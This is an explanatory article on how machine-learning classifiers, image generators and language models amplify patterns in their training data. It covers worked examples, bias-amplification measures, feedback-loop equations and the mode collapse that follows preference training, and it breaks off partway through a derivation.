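# How Deployed Models Amplify the Patterns in Their Training Data

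## What it means for a model to amplify its training data

A machine-learning model learns from a large collection of examples, such as photographs with tags or old loan applications with a record of who repaid. Training adjusts the model until it can predict the tags or repayment outcomes for new cases. The collection is the training data, and the frequencies and associations in it are the training distribution. The labels, pictures or text that the model produces in use also have frequencies and associations. A model amplifies a pattern when the pattern is stronger in its output, or in the data its use produces, than in a stated baseline, which is usually the training data.

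*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) interprets the literature on language models, the systems behind chatbots, as typically showing larger biases in the models' output than in the training text or in the people who wrote it. Because training pushes a model to fit its data, one might expect the model to be only as biased as the data, and better data to fix the problem. If the paper's interpretation is right, cleaning the data is still worth doing but is unlikely to be enough.

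Measuring amplification requires computing the same statistic on the training data and on the model's output. For image generators, *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) compares the share of pictures that fit a stereotype, such as male surgeons and female nurses, in the dataset and among the generated pictures. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) studies automated scoring of students who are still learning English. It measures the gap in high scores between those students and their classmates, then subtracts the gap in the labelled data from the gap in the model's scores. If human markers left a gap of 10 percentage points, a model with a gap of 14 points has amplified it by 4, a model with a gap of 10 has inherited it, and a model with a gap of 7 has dampened it. A model that inherits the gap may still be unfair, since the original 10 points may have been unjust.

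### Doctors and nurses

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a toy example that isolates the main mechanism. A dataset contains photographs of women who work in health care. Each woman is either a doctor or a nurse, but nothing in her photograph shows which, and there are twice as many nurses as doctors. A model can learn only that each woman has a two-thirds chance of being a nurse.

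The model's output then depends on the rule that turns this probability into a label. Under most-likely-answer prediction (argmax), the model always gives the answer it rates most probable. Because it assigns "nurse" a probability of two thirds on every photograph, it labels all of them "nurse" and none "doctor". Under sampling, the model gives each answer as often as its probability for it, so it labels a random two thirds of the photographs "nurse" and preserves the dataset's proportions.

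Labelling every photograph "nurse" is more accurate than sampling labels in proportion to the data, even though it labels no one a doctor. Suppose there are 900 photographs, 600 of nurses and 300 of doctors, and nothing in them indicates which is which. Labelling them all "nurse" gets 600 right, or 67%, and no rule can do better. Sampling assigns about 600 "nurse" labels and 300 "doctor" labels at random, which on average gets 400 of the nurses and 100 of the doctors right, or 56% of the photographs. But the first rule's 300 mistakes all label doctors as nurses, which raises the number of nurses from 600 to 900. Sampling makes about 400 mistakes but keeps the number of nurses near 600, because about 200 mistakes go in each direction and cancel out.

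So a well-trained model can still produce a distorted total. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) proved a version of this for classifiers, models that sort cases into categories. They define amplification as the share of cases a classifier puts in a category minus the category's true share. For a simple kind of bell-curve data, they worked out what the most accurate possible classifier would do. Suppose three quarters of cases belong to one category, and the inputs for the two categories differ on average by only half a standard deviation. By their formula, the best classifier then chooses the larger category about 99% of the time, and any correction would make it less accurate. The effect shrinks as the inputs become more informative, and in this setting it disappears when the two categories are equally common.

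Rounding a model's predictions into decisions can turn a very small difference between groups into a large one. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) imagine a company whose human recruiters hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones. A model that knows only an applicant's gender learns these two probabilities correctly. The company then rounds the model's scores, hiring everyone who scores at least one half, so it hires every man and no woman. The gap grows from 2 points to 100, of which Plecko and Bareinboim attribute 2 to the recruiters' decisions and 98 to the rounding. Rounding can also reduce a gap. If the recruiters had hired 10% of the women and 40% of the men, the same cut-off would reject everybody, and the 30-point gap would fall to zero.

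These cases are invented, but Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, got much the same result from a real image-recognition network. They briefly showed 50 people displays of twelve faces and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the displays were sadder, yet people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A network trained on those answers gave "more sad" for 65% of new displays. To find out why, Glickman and Sharot trained the network again on two artificial sets of labels with the same small bias toward "more sad". The labels in one set were correct apart from that bias, while those in the other were random, so the faces, like the health-care photographs, carried no information about the label.

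| Labels used in training | "More sad" in the labels | "More sad" in the network's output |
|---|---|---|
| Correct apart from the tilt | 53% | 53% |
| Participants' own judgements | 53% | 65% |
| Random apart from the tilt | 53% | 100% |

The tilt is the same in every row, but how well the picture predicts the label varies. The worse it predicts the label, the more the network favors the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot also showed the first participants' answers to a second group of people, who then judged new displays and chose "more sad" 55% of the time, statistically no different from the first group. Glickman and Sharot point out that the second group probably had the same natural bias to begin with, so this result doesn't show that people never amplify what they learn from.

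When totals matter more than single answers, sampling is the obvious remedy. *How to model Human Actions distribution with Event Sequence Data* (2025) studies models that forecast a series of events. Always taking the top answer often collapsed the forecast to the most common category, and sampling reduced the problem. One model in the paper uses no randomness. It divides the predicted events among the categories in proportion to their probabilities, using a method devised for apportioning a fixed number of seats.

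When a model samples its answers, errors in its probabilities carry over to its output, whether small or large. If the probabilities are within 2 points of the training distribution, no output frequency will drift by more than about 2 points. Always choosing the most likely answer does not necessarily distort the proportions either. It does no harm where the input determines the answer, and Taori and Hashimoto cite evidence that some classifiers that fit their training labels exactly, including the noise, reproduce the training proportions even when they always give the top answer. How much working systems exaggerate group differences therefore has to be measured case by case.

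### From a single step to a loop

In every case so far, data went in and output came out once. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, use the engineering term for this, an open-loop system. The loop closes when the output affects something earlier in the process: who is judged, what those people are like, what is measured about them, what happens to them, or which cases enter the next training set. For example, a voice assistant that understands non-native speakers poorly may lose them as users, and its later training data will then come from native speakers. Regular retraining does not create a loop if the new examples would have arrived whatever the model had decided. Pagan and colleagues found that loops can reduce a bias as well as preserve or reinforce it.

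Photo tagging shows how a deviation travels round. Some users accept the model's tags, others type their own, and the developer later collects the photographs and trains a new model on them. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each round uses only new photographs, that a fraction g of them carry the model's tags, and that the human tags always match the baseline. If the current model's output is d points away from the baseline, the new training data are g times d points away. Suppose too that training and prediction add a further error of δ points in the same direction every time. Then

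d(t+1) = g·d(t) + δ

where t counts the rounds. The number g is the loop gain, the fraction of a deviation in one round that reaches the next. When g lies between 0 and 1 the deviation stops growing at the point where one more round leaves it unchanged, that is, where d = g·d + δ. Solving for d gives δ/(1−g).

Suppose δ is 2 percentage points. With a gain of 0.5, the deviation in the first four rounds is 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 points, and it eventually settles at 4. With a gain of 0.8, it is 2, 3.6, 4.9 and 5.9 points, and it settles at 10. Testing only the first model would show a deviation of 2 points in both cases, so the test could not predict the final deviation. The deviation also takes longer to approach its final value at the higher gain, passing 90% of it in round 11 rather than round 4. Small errors in estimating the gain matter a good deal near the top of the range, since a gain of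 0.9 would lead to a final deviation of 20 points.

One-step amplification is the case where the gain g is 0 and the deviation is δ. If the gain is exactly 1, old deviations never fade and each round adds another 2 points. If it is above 1, a deviation grows even without new error until it reaches a limit, such as a share of 100%. The gain in the tagging example cannot exceed 1 because it is a share of the photographs. A gain above 1 requires a step that enlarges a small lead, as the hiring cut-off does when it turns 2 points into 100.

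Real loops seldom fit the equation exactly, and both g and δ may change from round to round. The health-care photographs show one way the equation fails. A model that always gives the top answer reaches 100% nurses in the first round, so its output cannot rise any further. But if half of the new photographs carry the model's tags, the share of nurses in the next training set still rises from 67% to 83%. If the developer then switches to a sampling model, it reproduces the 83% and shows no amplification against its own training data, even though its output is 17 points above what people originally recorded. Taori and Hashimoto avoid this problem by measuring every later model against the original human-labelled distribution. Their limit on how far a retrained model can drift comes from a recursion of the same general form as the equation above.

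### Four baselines

The training data are one of four things a model's output can be compared with. Another is a human population, the people whose answers the model imitates or replaces. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* claims amplification relative to both. Either claim could be true without the other, because the people who write most of the text on a subject may not resemble the public. A third comparison is with the true rate, where one exists, such as the actual proportion of sad displays in the face experiment.

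The remaining baseline is the same setting without the model. Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* explains that this requires describing a hypothetical scenario and comparing actual reach with the reach imagined there. Twitter had a control group for this comparison because, when it began to personalise its main feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of users with posts in reverse chronological order. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) uses this group to define amplification as a ratio, where 0% means that a set of posts reached the same proportion of users with or without personalisation, and 100% means that personalisation doubled its reach.

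The same output can count as amplification or not, depending on the baseline. In the first row of the table above, the network's output was "more sad" 53% of the time. That matches the rate in its training labels, so the network did not amplify them, but it overstated sadness by 3 points relative to the true rate of 50%.

Whether a model appears to amplify its training data can depend on which part of the data it is compared with. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) describes an image generator whose pictures of engineers show women 10% of the time. Women make up 25% of the engineers in its training images, so the generator appears to amplify the imbalance. But many of those images have captions that mention the person's gender, while the prompts given to the generator did not. Among training images whose captions leave gender out,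 women are also 10% of the engineers, so a comparison with those images shows no amplification.

A baseline can also contain the effects of earlier amplification. A simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* starts with 100 social media accounts whose interests all come from the same distribution. For fifty rounds, the ranking system gives some accounts an undeserved boost, and users follow a few of the accounts they see. The simulation then compares the ranked feed with a chronological feed of followed accounts. If the boost is small by then, the favoured accounts appear less often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so the measurement shows them losing reach. The ranking system still favours them unfairly, but they gained so many followers in the earlier rounds that the supposedly neutral chronological feed favours them even more.

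## How classifiers and image generators exaggerate group differences

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced the measure that most later work on bias amplification starts from, and applied it to two image-recognition models. They trained one on imSitu, a collection of photographs labeled with an activity and the people and things involved. The labels for a cooking photograph, for instance, include whether a man or a woman is cooking. They trained the other on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes labeled with the objects in view, and took each person's gender from human-written captions.

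For every activity, they calculated the share of men among the people doing it, once in the training labels and once in the model's predictions for new photographs. Men did the cooking in 33% of the training photographs but in only 16% of the predictions. In symbols, the bias of an activity o toward a gender g is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

where c counts the photographs that pair the activity with the gender. An activity leans toward whichever gender has a share above one half, and amplification is the increase in that gender's share. For cooking, the women's share rises from 67% to 84%, so the amplification is 0.17. The mean over the 212 activities in imSitu was 0.050, and the mean over 66 kinds of object in COCO was 0.036.

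Amplification varied widely around these means, and only 46% of the activities showed any. The mean was higher, at 0.072, for activities in which one gender held at least 70% of the roles. Men held 40% of the serving roles in the training data but only 12% in the predictions. For tuning, their share rose from 88% to 100%. Both models predict gender together with the activity or the objects, so when a photograph shows the person poorly, signs of cooking can push the prediction toward "woman". Taking the most likely answer then exaggerates the majority, as it did with the nurses.

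To correct this, Zhao and colleagues changed how the trained model picks its labels, without retraining it. The model normally gives each photograph the highest-scoring combination of labels. They also required that, for every activity, the men's share in the predictions across the whole batch fall within 5 percentage points of the men's share in the training data. Because this requirement applies to the batch as a whole, their procedure turns it into a penalty on individual scores, using a standard technique called Lagrangian relaxation. It labels all the photographs, checks each activity's total, and lowers the score of whichever gender exceeds its limit. It then relabels the photographs with the new scores, and repeats this up to 100 times.

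The procedure is most likely to change labels where "man" and "woman" had nearly equal scores, which helps explain why accuracy hardly changed. On imSitu's test photographs, accuracy fell from 24.14% to 24.01%, while mean amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025. On COCO's, mean amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.021. But men's share of cooking rose only from 16% to 20%, and 102 activities were still outside the 5-point margin, down from 149. The procedure also needs a large batch of photographs at once, and it assumes that their true proportions match the training data.

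### A score that can have the wrong sign

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalyzed the COCO predictions and found a simpler correction. The model had labeled 75.6% of the photographs "man", although men appeared in 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off for the "man" label until the two shares matched, which reduced the measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, a far larger drop than the batch procedure had achieved.

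The cut-off matters here for the same reason as in Plecko and Bareinboim's hiring example. They use the term "margin complement" for the rounded decision minus the original score. With a cut-off of one half, it is 0.4 for a photograph that scores 0.6 for "man" and −0.4 for one that scores 0.4. If these differences don't cancel out over all the photographs, rounding shifts the number labelled "man" away from the sum of the scores, and a different cut-off can shift it back.

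A score of 0.001 still doesn't prove that the model had almost stopped amplifying, because the score is flawed. Wang and Russakovsky constructed cases in which it gives plainly wrong answers. In one case, the groups are men and women, and the task is to spot whether someone is painting.

| | Painting | Not painting | Share painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 men | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| 30 women | 20 | 10 | 67% |

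Women are twice as likely as men to be painting. But there are three times as many men, so men make up 30 of the 50 painters, or 60%, and painting counts as a male activity under the original score. A model that labels every woman and no man as painting exaggerates the association between women and painting as far as possible. Yet men's share of the predicted painters falls from 60% to zero, so the original score is −0.6, which would indicate a large reduction in bias.

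The same thing happens in real data. COCO has about two and a half times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of its photographs with ovens, which is less than their overall share, so ovens are actually associated with women. The original score counts ovens as male because 56% is more than half. When the model predicted men in too few of the oven photographs, the score recorded a reduction of 10 points.

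Wang and Russakovsky therefore proposed a new measure. Write A for the group, T for the task label and T̂ for the model's prediction of that label. For each pairing of a group a with a label t, they compute

Δ = P(T̂ = t | A = a) − P(T = t | A = a)

which is how far the model raises or lowers the rate of the label within the group. They also set y = 1 if the group and the label occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated, that is, if P(A = a, T = t) > P(A = a)·P(T = t), and y = 0 otherwise. The measure is the average over all pairings of

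y·Δ + (1 − y)·(−Δ)

A model amplifies a pattern when it raises the rate of a label for a group that the data associate with that label, or lowers the rate for a group that the data associate with the label's absence.

In the painting example, men who paint make up 30 of the 120 people, or 0.25. This is less than the 0.75 × 0.417, or about 0.31, expected if gender and painting were unrelated, so y = 0 for men. The model lowers their rate of painting from one third to zero, which contributes +1/3. Women who paint make up 0.17 of the total, more than the expected 0.10, so y = 1 for women. The model raises their rate from two thirds to one, which also contributes +1/3. The average is +0.33, whereas the original score was −0.6.

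The measure is "directional" because it has a second version with the roles of A and T exchanged. The version above, written A→T, covers cases where a person's group affects the predicted task label. The other, T→A, covers cases where the task affects the predicted group. In COCO, men appeared in 70% of the training photographs with keyboards and 83% of the predicted ones. The increase could have come from predicting too many keyboards in photographs of men or from labelling women at keyboards as men. Among photographs of men, the model predicted keyboards in 0.20% of cases, when 0.32% contained them. Among photographs with keyboards, it labelled 78% of the people as men when 70% were. The amplification came from the gender predictions, so improving the object detector would not have helped. A developer who doesn't need gender labels can remove this kind of amplification by not predicting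 gender.

The two kinds of amplification moved in opposite directions when Wang and Russakovsky completely masked the people in the photographs. A→T amplification fell from 0.001 to −0.005 because the model had lost most of the cues by which gender could influence its object labels. T→A amplification rose from 0.027 to 0.049 because the model now had to guess gender from the objects. The original score rose from 0.010 to 0.019, which wrongly suggests that masking increased bias in both directions.

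### What a score of zero means

A perfectly accurate classifier scores zero on the directional measure. Each prediction equals the true label, so the predicted rate equals the true rate in every group and every Δ is zero. Reducing amplification therefore does not, in principle, conflict with accuracy, though some other fairness rules do. Demographic parity, for example, requires a classifier to give the favourable label to both groups at the same rate, which a perfectly accurate classifier fails to do whenever the true rates differ.

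Comparing accuracy between groups can't distinguish a model that amplifies a pattern from one that weakens it. Suppose 75% of the women in a set of photographs are painting, and two models are always right about the men. One model labels 65% of the women as painting, and the other labels 85%. Both could have the same accuracy gap between women and men, but only the second strengthens the link between women and painting.

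However, an inaccurate model can still have an amplification score of zero. *BRIDGE the Gap*, which studies automated scoring of students who are learning English, splits the measure into types of error. Within a group, the predicted rate of high marks minus the true rate equals the share of answers that are false positives (weak answers marked too high) minus the share that are false negatives (strong answers marked too low). If the two errors are equally common within each group, they cancel and amplification is zero, however many errors there are. Amplification in that work is how much more common false positives are among other students than among English learners, plus how much more common false negatives are among English learners than among other students.

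A model can amplify bias very little and still treat groups unequally. Wang and Russakovsky applied their measure of amplification to COMPAS, a system American courts use to predict which defendants will reoffend, and found almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off. But at every realistic cut-off, the share of non-reoffenders classed as high risk differed greatly between two racial groups. The training labels for such tools usually come from arrest records, which have biases of their own, so matching those labels is a doubtful aim.

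Other tasks have no true label to match. Wang and Russakovsky tested a language model that fills in missing words and measured how strongly occupations swayed its choice of pronoun. The same output had a T→A score of 0.137 against an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 against the counts in English Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data, and −0.125 against American labour statistics.

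### When a classifier amplifies

In ordinary photographs, group membership and the task are correlated in ways that nobody can fully control. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built datasets in which they set the correlation themselves. They took standard collections of small pictures of clothing, animals and objects, and randomly sorted the original categories into a positive and a negative class. Then they inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. Inversion stood in for group membership. It is unrelated to what a picture shows, and a network can detect it almost perfectly.

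Hall and colleagues set the strength of the link between inversion and class with a number ε, inverting a fraction 1/2 − ε of the positive pictures and 1/2 + ε of the negative ones. At ε = 0 inversion carries no information about the class, and at ε = 1/2 it determines the class. At ε = 0.3 they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones. A classifier that could detect only inversion would do best to call every inverted picture negative, and would be right 80% of the time. Although 20% of the inverted pictures are positive, it would label none of them positive, an amplification of 20 points. A classifier that recognised the contents perfectly would have no amplification. The experiments measure where real networks fall between these two cases.

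Using the A→T measure, Hall and colleagues found amplification at every intermediate strength of the link. It generally grew as the data became more biased, then fell near the maximum bias, where there was hardly any room left to exaggerate. Zhao and colleagues also found the most amplification in the most lopsided activities, so the pattern is not limited to inverted pictures.

Amplification fell and then rose as model capacity increased. Networks with few or narrow layers amplified a lot, mid-sized networks amplified least, and the largest amplified somewhat more than the mid-sized ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks rely on inversion because they can't extract the features that distinguish the classes. They suggest that large networks can extract both kinds of feature, and use inversion to become more confident in answers they could have reached without it. Their evidence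 for the second explanation is that amplification and overconfidence rose together in the larger networks, although the overall relation between the two was weak.

Weight decay, which limits a network's capacity by penalizing large weights, produced the same V-shaped pattern. Accuracy was highest at a weight decay of 0.00019, and amplification was lowest at 0.00052. Tuning for accuracy in this experiment would therefore bring developers close to the least biased setting, but not exactly to it.

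Amplification rose as the training sample grew, then declined once there was enough data to learn the classes properly. Networks trained on very small samples amplified little, apparently because they memorised chance features of the sample and did not learn the link between inversion and class.

Amplification also varied greatly during training. It was strongest early on, when the networks were accurate on pictures that fitted the majority pattern but very poor on the exceptions. It fell as they learned to recognise the contents, then rose slightly near the end. Hall and colleagues suspected the networks were learning inversion first because it was easier. To test this, they swapped the two roles, so that the networks had to classify pictures as inverted or not, and the contents defined the group. Early in training, the networks now weakened the bias in the data, but most of this effect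 disappeared later.

Hall and colleagues varied the difficulty more finely by blending a picture representing the class with one representing the group. When the class picture dominated the blend, the networks weakened the bias in the training data. As the group picture became more visible, the amplification score rose and eventually turned positive, meaning that the networks exaggerated the bias. This is the study's strongest evidence for a general cause, because the researchers changed how hard the class was to recognise relative to the group while holding the bias in the data fixed. However, the experiment used only small pictures with two classes and two artificial groups. A developer working with real people usually can't make the class easier to recognise, and measuring how easy the group is to recognise may require building the gender or race detector that the developer wanted to avoid.

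The students' science answers in *BRIDGE the Gap* suggest that the same conditions occur outside the laboratory. Even among answers with the same score, a simple classifier could distinguish English learners from other students fairly well by their writing. High-scoring answers by English learners were also rare, at under 1% of all responses. On five test questions, the scoring models widened the gap in top marks by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap in the human marks. This increase is much smaller than the 17 points for cooking, but it consistently disadvantaged English learners.

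The remedy in that work was to have a language model rewrite strong answers by other students in the style of English learners, and to add 20 of these per question to the training data. Amplification fell from 0.97 points to −0.14 on one question but rose slightly on another, from 1.56 to 1.70. The results also varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. On one question, the mean was 1.35 points and the standard deviation was 1.02. Wang and Russakovsky had found in 2021 that differences in the starting point affect fairness measures much more than accuracy, and that 25 of 48 recent papers on fairness gave no error bars.

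### Amplification from balanced data

Balancing the data does not always prevent amplification. In the bell-curve example of Leino and colleagues, amplification vanished when the two categories were equally common. But *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) shows that a different kind can arise even when the groups are the same size and no misleading feature is linked to either.

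Their definition concerns errors instead of labels. Train a separate model on each group, and record the gap between the two models' errors on new data. Then train one model on both groups together, and record the gap between its errors on the two groups. The measure is

amplification = (error gap of the joint model) / (error gap of the separate models)

A value above 1 means that pooling the data widened the difference. The result can't be compared with Zhao and colleagues' 0.050, because a model's errors could become more unequal without the model associating either group more strongly with any label.

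Subramonian and colleagues derived formulas for this ratio in ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs and penalises large weights. They first pass the inputs through a random transformation, whose size stands in for the number of parameters in a neural network. The two groups can differ in the spread of their inputs, the noise in their labels and the true relation between inputs and labels. The formulas are exact only as the amount of data and the number of inputs grow without limit, but simulations at finite sizes matched them closely.

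The same balanced data can produce amplification or its opposite, depending on the model's size. A model with about as many parameters as training examples can only just fit them all, noise included, and its errors on new data tend to rise sharply. If the groups are equally large, each separate model has half the examples, so this rise comes at half as many parameters. When there are more inputs than examples, the separate models' gap peaks first, and the ratio falls below 1. At double that size, the joint model's gap peaks, and the ratio rises well above 1. For still larger models, the ratio settles above 1. A heavy penalty on the weights or a short training run brings it back to about 1.

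Pooling can also help the worse-off group. Subramonian and colleagues trained a neural network on handwritten digits randomly coloured red or green. They deliberately mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red. A network trained on both learned from the cleaner red labels and did about equally well on the two colours, so the ratio fell far below 1. The theory covers only linear models with bell-curve inputs. The experiment is some evidence that its predictions also hold for neural networks, but it tested only one artificial case.

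The directional measure can also fail on balanced data. Suppose half the men and half the women in the training data are painting, and the model labels 60% of the women and 40% of the men as painting. The model has created an association between gender and painting that the data don't contain, but its score is zero. Because the two are unrelated in the data, y = 0 for both groups, and the two values of Δ, +0.1 and −0.1, cancel. Hall and colleagues' finding of no amplification at ε = 0 is therefore less informative than it looks, since the formula can hardly give any other result there.

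*DPA* (2024) proposes a measure that avoids this problem. It tests how well a second model can predict the task label from the group, first with the true labels and then with the classifier's predictions. The score is the difference between the two results divided by their sum. In the painting example, gender doesn't help predict the true labels but does help predict the classifier's labels, so the score is positive. As before, a second version measures the opposite direction, from task to group.

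People also belong to several groups at once, and recent work has tried to measure amplification for combinations of attributes. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, found that an existing measure is unstable because it weights every combination equally, even those with only a handful of examples. On COCO, one of their models scored 7.88, but only 0.73 when they left out combinations with too few training examples. They also object to comparing predictions on test data with proportions in the training data, as the measures since Zhao and colleagues' have often done, because if the two sets differ, the score mixes the model's distortion with a change in the population.

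Their alternative, Scaled Bias Amplification, compares the predictions with the true labels of the test data only, which deals with the change in population. It divides each gap by the square root of the attribute's frequency, so that rare attributes still count. But it uses the absolute size of each gap, so despite its name it measures distortion in either direction. A model that weakens an association by 5 points gets the same score as one that strengthens it by 5.

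### Image generators and mismatched captions

Image generators are harder to assess than classifiers. Researchers can check a classifier's prediction for a photograph against a true label, but the prompt "a photo of an engineer" has no correct gender. A generator also starts from random noise and produces a different picture each time, so the argument about always choosing the most likely answer doesn't directly apply to it.

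Seshadri and colleagues, whose engineers showed how a baseline can mislead, measured the effect on a large scale in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They gave it four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a/an" followed by one of 62 occupations, and generated 500 pictures for each prompt and occupation. For comparison, they sampled 500 training images for each occupation from those whose captions mention it. An automatic classifier judged the apparent gender of the person in every picture. For each occupation they then calculated

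amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training images. The formula gives the extra distance from an even split. They left out occupations that leaned toward different genders in the two sets.

The average was 12.57 points, but some of this apparently strong exaggeration may arise because 59.5% of the captions stated the person's gender and none of the prompts did. Caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among training images of mechanics, the captions gave the gender for 68% of the women and only 30% of the men. If 20 of 100 mechanics pictured are women, removing the images whose captions state a gender leaves about 6 women and 56 men, so the women's share drops from 20% to about 10% before any model has been trained.

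The captions also differed from the prompts in other ways. Captions containing "president" often described the head of a company or an association, while the generator produced pictures of national leaders when given the word. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the 500 captions for each occupation that were closest in meaning to the prompts. They tried each correction alone and then both together.

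| Text given to the generator | Training images used for comparison | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Short prompts | Captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Short prompts | Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Short prompts | Similar captions that don't state a gender | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves | The same captions | 0.68 |
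| The captions themselves, if they don't state a gender | The same captions | 2.05 |

The last two rows use the training captions as prompts, which removes the mismatch altogether. The 0.68 makes the generator look better than it is, because many of those captions state the gender and the generator followed them 98% of the time. The 2.05 better reflects its behavior when the prompt doesn't specify gender. Both figures are small, but the 0.68 was still statistically distinguishable from zero.

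The 4.35 figure averages very different results. The remaining amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of a/an…" and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of a/an…". Of these two results, only the first could be due to chance. The generator produced mostly men when asked for a portrait photo of an attorney, but mostly women when asked for an attorney at work. Some of the remaining amplification may come from wording differences that the corrections missed, and some may come from CLIP, the separately trained component that converts the prompt into numbers. CLIP's training data are not public.

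So most of the 12.57 points came from comparing captions with prompts that were worded differently, and the generator largely reproduces the proportions that go with the wording it receives. Even though the corrections account for this, someone who types a short prompt still gets pictures that are more lopsided than the training images for that occupation as a whole. If captions are the main source, developers should be able to reduce the imbalance by rewriting them to resemble the prompts people use, and Seshadri and colleagues suggest trying this.

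### Sampling settings

The comparisons with captions treat bias as a fixed property of the trained generator. *How I Met Your Bias*, from December 2025, shows that it also depends on settings that a user can change afterwards. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which begins with random noise and removes it in a series of steps until a picture appears. At each step the model can make one estimate that takes the prompt into account and another that ignores it. A setting called the guidance scale, w, combines them:

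guided estimate = (estimate with prompt) + w × [(estimate with prompt) − (estimate without prompt)]

At w = 0, the model uses only the estimate made with the prompt. A larger w pushes the picture further in the direction that separates the prompt from everything else. This makes pictures sharper and more typical but less varied, and where the training data contain a stereotype, the typical picture is stereotyped.

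The experiments used small models trained on data with a known bias: handwritten digits whose background colour usually matched the digit, and faces in which most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. The share of generated pictures that fitted the pattern could fall below its share in the training data at low guidance, and rose above that share at high guidance. Whether the same trained model amplified the bias therefore depended on the guidance setting.

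The number of steps had a similar effect. With few steps, the models produced more exceptions to the pattern than the training data contained, and with many steps they produced fewer. *How I Met Your Bias* suggests that taking fewer, larger steps introduces early errors that push some pictures toward rarer combinations, and that later steps refine the pictures without undoing the change. The experiments don't test this hypothesis separately.

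In Stable Diffusion 2.1, changing the number of steps moved the share of men among pictures of lawyers from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women went from about one picture in 20 to one in 77. The score for picture quality levelled off early while the share of men kept rising, so in this case stopping sooner would have sacrificed little quality. This change in bias isn't evidence of amplification, because nobody calculated a matching baseline from the training captions.

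The shift of 3.8 points is nearly as large as the 4.35 points of amplification that remained after Seshadri and colleagues matched the captions. One can't be subtracted from the other, because the results come from different versions of Stable Diffusion and the 3.8-point shift is for a single occupation, lawyers. But a different choice of settings might enlarge or remove a remainder of a few points, so a figure for a generator's amplification is hard to interpret without the settings that produced it.

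It is also unclear which settings show what the model has learned. *How I Met Your Bias* proposes using a very large number of steps, since that comes closest to solving the model's equations exactly. But some samplers add fresh noise during generation, and in the digit experiments bias rose with the amount of this noise. The number of steps affected bias in those experiments only when the sampler added noise.

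## Loss of variety in language models after preference training

A language model normally writes by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As with the health-care photographs, sampling keeps the proportions in the output close to those in the training data if the model's probabilities match that data. But the models behind chatbots go through later training that changes the probabilities, and sampling can't correct for that.

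A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents plausibly but often doesn't answer questions. Developers then train it on requests paired with good replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning. After that, they usually train it on human preferences. People pick the better of two replies to the same request, and developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which scores any reply. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from the choices without a separate reward model but has the same ideal solution.

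A model shows mode collapse when its outputs repeat or resemble one another more than samples from the target distribution do. The target might be the base model's own text or the answers of the people the model stands in for. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues report in *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) that 59% of the stories in a dataset written by GPT-4 begin with "Once upon a time", and that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. People presumably write about many cities more often than Valparaíso, so a collapsed model doesn't always settle on the most common answer in its training text.

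Model collapse is the progressive loss of rare cases and accuracy when developers train generative models on earlier models' output. It is different from mode collapse, which can occur without this repeated training from one model to the next.

### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what preference training does when raters disagree. Suppose a request has two possible replies, y and y′, and a share p of raters prefers y. The reward model gives them scores r(y) and r(y′). Under the standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers y is

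exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))]

This equals p when exp(r(y)) and exp(r(y′)) are in the ratio p to 1 − p. Only the difference between the scores matters, so we can set r(y) = ln p and r(y′) = ln(1 − p).

Reinforcement learning then looks for the probabilities π that maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the probabilities given by a reference model, usually the model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the reference. It is the average of ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the new model's replies. The number β sets how heavily training penalises that distance.

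At the best solution, moving a little probability from one reply to the other can't improve the total. That is only true if r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] has the same value for both replies. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Putting in r(y) = ln p turns the last factor into p^(1/β), so

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

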